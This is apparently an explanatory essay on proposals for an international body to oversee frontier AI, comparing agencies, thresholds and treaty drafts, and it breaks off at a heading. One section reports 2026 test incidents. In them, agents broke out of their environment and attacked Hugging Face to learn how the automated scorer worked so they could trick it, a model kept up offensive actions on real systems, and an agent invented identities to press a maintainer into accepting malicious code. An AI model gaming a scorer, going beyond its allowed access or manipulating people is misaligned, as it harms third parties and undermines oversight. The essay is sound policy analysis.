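# An International Body to Oversee Frontier AI, and Who Should Write the Plans for Deploying It

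## What would be overseen, and what existing international agencies do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A few companies build these systems, and since 2023 the heads of those companies have been asking for outside oversight. One proposal is for an international agency with the right to inspect. An inspector needs rules to check against, but the companies have left many of them unspecified, including which tests a new model must pass, what result would stop them from using it, and who decides.

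The request for an international body goes back to *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two of its co-founders. They argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The AI agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a company deployed a system. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The three men wrote only briefly about the conduct of individual companies, saying that each should meet "an extremely high standard of acting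 responsibly".

By September 2026, the request had grown to include slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common standards among companies in democracies, then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that other company heads backed him "while stopping short of helping sketch out the details".

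### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Frontier models are the most capable of these, so which models count as frontier changes as better ones arrive. The leading companies are mostly American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are behind them.

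To train a model, engineers first run a very large body of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts that data well. A second phase, post-training, makes the model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a regulator's rules apply, will therefore miss part of what makes a model dangerous if it counts only the first phase.

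Before customers see the model, the company's own staff often use it to write code and help build the next one, which is called internal deployment. Trusted partners, such as a government testing institute, may get access next. External deployment comes last. The company may offer the model as a service on its own computers, which it can switch off later. Some developers instead release the model as a file that anyone can download, and they cannot recall it afterward.

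An overseer could act at any of these points, with different tools at each:

1. Before training, it could track chips and electricity and make developers register large runs. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that tracking compute and energy might make an agency workable at all.
2. During training, it could place people inside the company. Amodei wants his evaluators to assess training processes as well as finished models.
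3. Before internal deployment, it could require tests and security measures while the model still has no access to the company's systems.
4. Before release, it could approve the model, refuse it, or restrict who gets it.
5. After release, it could collect reports of incidents and order a developer to withdraw a service.

### Evaluations, audits and plans

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or whether it lies to get a task done. An audit is broader, with an outside examiner checking a developer's systems, safeguards and conduct against a stated standard. The examiner will want logs, security records and staff interviews as well as evaluation results. An embedded evaluator is an examiner who works inside the company, with access close to an employee's.

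A safety framework is a company's published policy that sets out levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards the company says it will apply at each. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and they describe most risk management in the industry as still voluntary. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough for one stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs, where the operator must make the argument and the regulator looks for flaws in it. A deployment plan is a written statement of what a developer will do before and after deploying a system of a given capability. It covers the tests, the safeguards, the conditions for stopping and who decides.

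A plan is specific if an outsider could catch the company breaking it. OpenAI's "extremely high standard" is not specific because no particular act would clearly violate it. A specific plan could, for example, require an outside team to run ten agreed hacking tests before any employee gives the model unsupervised access to company servers. If the model completed more than two, access would stay off until a named safety committee voted to allow it, and the company would have to publish the vote within 30 days. These numbers are hypothetical, but stating exact numbers in a plan lets people dispute them.

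Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators comes nearer to this standard. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes teams with offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anyone can check whether the evaluators have this access. But admitting them does not commit a company to any particular response to what they find.

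### The test incidents of 2026

During 2026 models under test broke into real computer systems on several occasions, and calls for oversight since then have leaned on these cases.

The largest incident began inside OpenAI, which was running several models on a set of hacking problems, some of them possibly unsolvable. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the company's own investigation and a second one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The models were working as agents, which use software tools over many steps. They got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board, 700 of which later joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying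 to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

A second group of cases involved one supplier, Irregular, which runs hacking tests for AI developers. In its exercises, a model had to retrieve information from a fictional company in an environment that was meant to be closed but was mistakenly connected to the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during such a test in May. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real.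 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had similar cases. Irregular says that it told the developers in late July, and they made their disclosures separately over seven weeks.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces the incidents at four companies to one badly configured test environment, and so treats them as a failure to manage a supplier rather than as evidence of what models can do. This is right about how the models got online but less convincing about what they did next. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, because its Claude models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, after a longer study of what had by then become four incidents. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and it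 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to the models' tendency to read evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on, and to their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents. It also conceded that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", misalignment being behaviour at odds with what a developer intends.

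Government testers had an incident too. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. This time the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to measure the most the models could do.

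Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet. These cases can't confirm that forecast. They are better evidence of how long a developer can go without knowing what its own models have done. OpenAI went about a week, while Anthropic went about seven months without knowing about one of its four incidents, which dated from January and which a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed.

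All of these incidents happened during testing, so an agency that oversaw only public releases would have had no authority over any of them. An agency that ran its own tests would need to contain them better than the British institute did.

### Agencies that serve as models

People who propose an international body for AI usually model it on an existing one. Six bodies come up repeatedly, and their powers differ a great deal.

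| Agency | What it does | Can it inspect? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons; promotes civilian uses | Yes, in states that have accepted its safeguards | Barely; it can suspend a member's privileges and report a state to the UN Security Council |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards for international flight | It audits states' aviation authorities, not airlines | No fines; it publishes serious safety concerns, and other states may then restrict flights |
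| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and monitors the chemical industry | Yes, including private plants | It can suspend a member's rights and refer grave cases to the UN |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing | Through peer reviews of countries, with visits | It publishes lists of deficient countries and can call on members to take countermeasures |
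| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published climate science | No | No |
| CERN | Runs a shared European laboratory for particle physics | No | No |

None of the six agencies can fine a company or close a plant. They depend on states for enforcement, as when the Security Council imposes sanctions or banks become wary of a country on the FATF's list. The parties that answer to them are also mostly governments. OPCW inspectors do visit private chemical plants, but they can do so because the host state has joined a treaty and passed laws to let them in. OpenAI's 2023 proposal included a power to restrict deployment, and none of the six has a comparable power over private firms. A body with that power would need either a stronger treaty than any of the six has or national governments willing to enforce its findings.

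### What the United Nations has set up

The UN already has two bodies for AI, which resemble the IPCC more than any other body in the table. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, created them. They grew out of an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 and the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that member states adopted in 2024.

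The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel writes one report a year summarizing existing research, which the Assembly requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss cooperation. It lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and produces a summary written by the two co-chairs. The Assembly confined both bodies to non-military AI and told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. Neither body can inspect developers, demand documents or impose penalties.

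The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker put attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries. In the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI. The panel presented a preliminary report there and, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute for sustainable development, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) list what Guterres announced at the meeting: a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a network for building skills and an initiative on environmental transparency. Their list does not include oversight of frontier developers. The United Nations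 (2026) has set the next Dialogue for New York in May 2027.

Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the companies' new enthusiasm for oversight was unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. The first chance to give the panel and the Dialogue "more teeth" comes when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, in 2027 or 2028. He also complained that companies calling on governments to work together had not taken part in any meaningful way when the UN discussed AI. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, and suggested that countries might agree to detect AI incidents and share information about them. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert body on AI, said "the brakes sit with a handful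 of AI companies" and with the few governments that host them.

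## The case for an international inspectorate

Nighat Dad complained that a handful of companies and their host governments decide how fast frontier AI develops. If so, most governments have no say in it, and the case for an international inspectorate starts there. Supporters also argue that AI can do damage far from the country where it was built, that a company loses ground if it slows down and its rivals don't, and that countries without frontier companies bear risks they cannot examine.

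### Damage abroad, competition and dependence

On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), a review of that month's UN meetings. Australian officials can investigate the breach within Australia, but they have no authority over how a company in California runs its agents.

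An American regulator with enough power might have prevented that breach, so damage abroad does not by itself prove the need for a global agency. The argument for one rests on incentives. The US gets much of the income from its AI companies, while some of the damage falls on people who cannot vote there. A national regulator may therefore settle for less caution than the rest of the world would choose.

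To see the argument about competition, suppose two companies are each about to release a model, and three more months of testing would make either model much safer. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it gives up three months of sales. Both might prefer to wait together, but neither can check what the other is doing, so each has reason to fear waiting alone. An inspector with access to both companies could tell each what the other was doing.

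Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the UN Security Council that the race comes from the companies' own choices: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

Any one company could slow down at any time, but it could not make the others follow. An international inspectorate might help with that. How much it helps depends on why companies race. Inspectors' reports may be enough if companies race because they fear each other. If they race because they expect to win, they will probably continue despite inspections, and only an inspectorate with the power to stop them would make a difference.

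As for dependence, Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, who both served on the UN's advisory group on AI, argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that most states cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI and that many will end up importing rules and tools that others designed without them.

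The Netherlands found out in June 2026 how little say it had over its access to American AI models, when Anthropic switched off two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after an American export-control decision. In written answers to parliament, the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed that Dutch and other European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision, with no European input and no right of appeal. The episode is evidence of dependence more than of danger, and an inspectorate could not have reversed the order. But a government that relies on a model it can neither examine nor be sure of keeping has an obvious reason to want a say wherever decisions about it are made.

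These worries call for different powers, so an agency could address one well and fail at the others. Addressing damage abroad mostly requires states to report quickly to one another when something goes wrong. Addressing competition requires inspections, and perhaps a limit that binds every developer at once. To address dependence, countries without their own laboratories need evidence about models in a form they can read and trust.

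### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

The 2023 post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI gives an agency more power than any of the later proposals described below. The three men thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. For systems of that kind, they named five powers:

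- The agency could inspect systems. The three men did not say what inspectors would see. Someone who may only type questions into a finished model learns much less than someone who can read the training records and the staff's messages.
- It could require audits, so a developer would have to admit an outside examiner even if it did not want one.
- It could test whether developers complied with safety standards. Somebody would have to write the standards first, and the post names no one for the job.
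- It could restrict the degree of deployment. This allows for steps between full release and a ban. An agency might, for example, let a company use a model internally, or offer it to a few hospitals, while refusing general release.
- It could impose conditions on security. A thief who copies the file that holds a model's internal numbers can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so an agency might refuse to let a company hold a very capable model on poorly protected computers.

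The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. An agency can estimate computing power before training starts, from the chips and the electricity. It can measure capability only once there is a model to test, so it has to test some models that turn out to be below the threshold. Altman and his colleagues gave no figure for either threshold, though they clearly meant it to be high. In 2023 they thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and they did not want the agency to dilute its work by covering such systems. It is unclear whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 would have been above the threshold.

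The agency's scope would be narrow too. It should concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The post also contains an early discussion of pacing. Leading developers could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, or major governments could set up one project that many existing efforts could join. The post gives no method for measuring the rate, so a developer could not know when it had reached the limit.

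OpenAI imagined reaching an international authority in steps. Companies would begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries would then put the requirements into effect. The agency would inherit methods already tried in practice, and work could start before there was a treaty. But companies would write the first version of their own rules, and the plan has no dates or conditions for moving from one step to the next. By 2026 the voluntary step was well under way, while the international step had hardly begun. Companies had published safety frameworks and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Chesterman and Hall object that voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority".

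The three men did not want the agency to prevent superintelligence. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might not work. Campaigners for a treaty to halt superintelligence disagree. The post calls for strong public oversight of deployment, with people around the world democratically deciding the bounds for AI systems, but the three men admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

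### Altman's later versions

Altman returned to the nuclear comparison in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”* (Kalak, 2026) reports that he proposed a body like the IAEA, which would coordinate efforts to assess the risks of powerful AI and to make its development more transparent. He said it was needed because centralising the technology in one company or country could be disastrous. Kalak mentions no power to restrict deployment, but this may just be an omission, since the article is a short news item that draws on the Indian press.

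Altman proposed a looser version in the *Financial Times* on 2 July, calling for a "simple framework", which Chesterman and Hall describe as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. They thought it better than leaving every country to improvise, but pointed out that it left out the UN, days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. A forum led by one government might be quicker to set up than a UN body, but it would do much less for a country like the Netherlands, whose difficulty in June was that the US had made a decision without it.

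### The leaders' call of September 2026

Governments made their own proposal that September, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, did much of the recruiting. Støre had been following the AI companies' warnings. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, governments would have stepped in (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The comparison holds for governments' motive to step in but less well for their means, because governments already license arms makers and employ officials to step in, and few have the equivalent for AI.

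*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that when Støre texted other leaders, Canada's Mark Carney answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Carney had his own idea for a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them.

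Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the joint text on Monday 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories that day came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. When the Dutch government published the text a day later, the number of countries had risen to 21 (Stanciuc, 2026). The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

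The leaders addressed one request to each of three groups:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust.
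3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (AFP, 2026) described the leaders' request to companies as a call for binding safety measures. The request itself is not binding, because testing becomes mandatory only when a law requires it. The leaders did not say which law or regulator would compel companies to test.

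They were just as cautious about the new institution. To "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or only giving states the tools to check on one another. Crossing a capability threshold would lead to a meeting where states might decide something, but the institution would have no stated power to hold a developer back while they talked.

Testing before deployment would have done little to prevent the year's incidents, because they all happened during tests. Giving outside evaluators access and sharing incident reports would address the problem more directly.

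The signatories' weak position explains some of their caution. The leading developers are headquartered in the US and China, so the signatories have no authority of their own to inspect them. A large group of countries could in principle refuse to buy models that no independent evaluator had examined, but the signatories did not threaten to do this. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed the leaders' appeals but said the urgency of the situation called for practical solutions.

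### What the Security Council heard

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's debate that week, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting and had to show that the subject belonged in a body that deals with international peace and security. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

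Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the members.

Bengio made the most demanding proposal. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license nuclear power, according to *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that needs a licence has to wait and supply evidence that it should be allowed to proceed, whereas an inspected company goes ahead while the inspector looks for problems. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". If that is correct, an honest licensing authority would have to turn some of them down. However, national regulators, rather than the IAEA, license nuclear plants, so a similar system for AI would put the power to refuse in national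 hands and leave the international body to check other things.

Bengio also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote designs that are safe from the start (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, quick and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn one another about vulnerabilities. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and keep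 them safe. That is close to demanding a safety case before construction, which would be a severe rule if an outsider judged the evidence but would change very little if the company did. In Xinhua's account of the speech, he does not say who would judge the evidence, or propose anything like the 2023 power to restrict deployment.

Amodei divided his requests by how hard they would be to agree on. Every country might accept a few narrow prohibitions, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also wanted global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security. Of the three company heads, he put the most weight on verification, which two wary competitors would need before either agreed to wait.

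Delangue spoke as a victim of OpenAI's agents. According to Stanciuc, Delangue's company had counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He also worried about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few countries and the rest, and he wanted more open-source AI to spread control more widely. His support for open-source AI is hard to reconcile with a strict inspectorate, which could act only before a developer made a model available for download.

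All four speakers wanted a way to report incidents. States could set one up without founding an agency, and it would have helped Hugging Face learn sooner whose agents it was dealing with. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and a duty to report would not have shortened the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders who could search the traces might have shortened those delays.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the companies' testimony as an admission that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The American representative rejected any new global governance structure, while China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026).

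### Paris, Barbados and Manchester

Britain, France and Japan, all missing from the September call, signed a different text on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, along with six other governments and nine companies (Government.nl, 2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta or SpaceX.

The Paris signatories went further than the September leaders on one point. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting a model down "including during training and internal use", when a rule about release has no effect. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository, which would help a country with no evaluators of its own.

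The signatories were vaguer about outside access. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves a reluctant company plenty of room to refuse. The safety standards will be those that national authorities establish or recognise. The signatories saw value in exploring whether a new international mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help.

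On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They agreed to look for ways in which their countries' initiatives could reinforce cooperation, but the statement creates no legal obligations. In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called for an international framework within a year.

Britain has its own initiative, but it has no agreed text. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Miliband had told the Security Council in September that Britain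 wanted a single set of global standards, Borenstein and Peltz reported.

The G20 is a well-chosen venue in that its members include all six of the large powers that Stanciuc found missing from the September call. But it works by consensus, and it has no permanent staff, so another body would have to carry out any independent checks its members agreed on.

### An agency for standards and evidence

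Chesterman and Hall want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with much milder powers than OpenAI had in mind. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety testing, evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, help governments build up their own regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They say it would not be a world government for AI, nor would it "license every model". Taken literally, this leaves room for licensing some models, but their list of the agency's tasks does not include licensing.

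Some of this overlaps with the research summaries of the UN's scientific panel. Unlike the panel, an agency would have staff to help a regulator in, say, Nairobi read a developer's test results and decide whether to believe them. It would not need to invent the tests, because a group of national AI institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is already working on shared methods. The agency could host that work permanently and extend it beyond wealthy states.

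The proposal's big advantage is that it could start soon. Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies, without waiting for a universal treaty. They name Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states among the possible founders. They write that the US and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start.

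This proposal addresses dependence well and damage abroad in part, but it does little about competition. A company in a hurry could agree with the agency's testing standard and still release its model without meeting it. With no right of entry, the agency would also know only what companies chose to tell it. The proposal's supporters can fairly reply that inspectors need standards to inspect against, so someone has to write them under any of the proposals.

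### What the proposals leave blank

Side by side, the four written proposals look like this. "Not stated" marks a cell that their authors left empty.

| Proposal | Trigger | Access | Power to block | Membership | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | A threshold of capability or of resources such as compute; no figure | The agency could inspect systems and require audits | Yes; it could restrict deployment and impose security conditions | Not stated, beyond "international" | Not stated |
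| Chesterman and Hall, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated; a forum for sharing information | None among its listed tasks | A willing coalition first, wider later | Not stated |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Capability thresholds, undefined; crossing one leads to a meeting | "Sufficient access" for qualified evaluators | Not stated | UN member states | Not stated |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Not stated; it covers "frontier models" | Independent evaluators, where appropriate | None internationally; developers keep their own means of shutdown | Nine governments and nine companies so far | Not stated |

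The funding column is entirely empty. Funding needs early attention because an inspectorate would have to hire people who could otherwise work at the companies they inspect, and it would need a great deal of computing power to run its own tests. If companies paid through fees, they would be financing their own inspector. If states paid, as the IAEA's members do, the largest contributors would gain influence over the inspectorate. Donations, on which the UN's AI bodies partly rely, would not cover the salaries or the computing.

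Nobody has set a numerical threshold either. Until somebody does, a developer can agree to the principle without knowing whether it covers the model it is training now.

OpenAI's proposal is the only one of the four in which an international body could keep a model off the market, and OpenAI is itself a company that such a body would regulate. The three later proposals rely on information from evaluations, incident reports and shared findings. That could be enough to reassure companies that would gladly slow down if they knew their rivals were doing the same, but it would not stop a company that had read the reports and still thought it could win.

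## The case for a treaty body that would stop superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would stop even a company that still thought it could win the race to superintelligence. States that joined would ban the development of superintelligence, limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and set up an agency to check compliance. The draft also includes numerical thresholds and a funding rule, which the other proposals lack.

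The proposed treaty to stop superintelligence has two versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and the book's website has one version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Four of their colleagues published the other in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Most of the text and nearly all of the numbers are the same, but they put different states in charge.

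### Why an audit before release may come too late

A pre-release audit takes place when the model already exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. If it turns out to be dangerous enough, it may already be impossible to contain. The company may also be using it internally to design a more capable successor.

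The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument. Models broke into real systems while companies were still testing them, and Anthropic had not learned from its own audits how badly its models would behave. These incidents are evidence that harm can come before release. They are much weaker evidence that a model could escape control for good, because people regained control each time.

Even if an auditor spotted the danger in time, the company would still need a way to make the model safe, and Scher and colleagues think nobody has one. No one can edit a model's internal numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers still fail at easier problems, such as preventing models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, and a regulator would know no more than they do.

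The paper notes that many experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at around 10%, and that governments tolerate nothing close to this risk from nuclear plants. It argues from that figure and does not try to prove that superintelligence would be fatal. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, likewise calls outright prevention the common-sense response.

The argument works better against audits before release than against the evaluators Amodei proposes, who would work inside a company during training. Those evaluators could test a partly trained model and ask for a halt. MIRI's own treaty relies on such testing for medium-sized training runs. For the largest runs, MIRI's researchers don't trust any test, because nobody knows at what size the danger begins. They compare the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and say the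 right response is to brake.

### Who would be in charge

The book's version creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three organs:

- The Conference of the Parties includes every member state, with one vote each. It meets at least once a year, sets policy, adopts the budget and elects part of the Executive Council.
- The Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the other ten serve two-year terms. It approves inspections of suspected sites by majority vote.
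- The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, tracks chips, reviews training runs and classifies research. In an emergency the Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Member states would pay for the agency on a scale based on their UN contributions.

The permanent members have no veto here, so the other members could outvote the US on an inspection of a data centre in California. Scher and colleagues avoid this by starting with a Council of two, the US and China, which must agree on every decision. A Coalition Technical Body does the work of the Secretariat. But either country could then block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each country to rely on its own intelligence services as well, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both governments.

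The two-country version offers less to states that worry about dependence. They could join and attend a review conference every three years, but the United States and China could amend the agreement without their votes.

### The limits on training

Engineers measure training compute in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The treaty limits the number of operations in a training run, and separately limits how many chips anyone may keep outside a registered facility. The chip limit is measured in units of Nvidia's H100.

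| Activity | Rule | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free, with no report | 16 H100s take about a week to reach the limit |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The state reports the run in advance; the agency can refuse or pause it | The upper end costs around $1 million |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from specific exemptions | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
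| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations | Small adjustments stay legal |
| Running a model older than the treaty | Allowed | Existing chatbots stay available |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in a registered facility | 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

For a run in the middle band, the agency would receive all the training code and supervised access to the data, and could ask for copies of the partly trained model. In the book's version, a run counts as approved if the agency hasn't replied after 30 days, unless it has asked for more time. The stricter proposal from Scher and colleagues requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and lets developers use only training methods on an approved list.

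The limit on chips supports the limit on operations. Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A company using 16,000 of them equally well would need less than a day.

These limits are very low by current standards. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took more than ten times the permitted maximum compute. MIRI defends the low figure on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and that better methods would make a model of the same size more capable by the time a treaty came into force. Its researchers admit they would still be gambling that 10²⁴ operations is too few to produce superintelligence.

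### Registered chips and banned research

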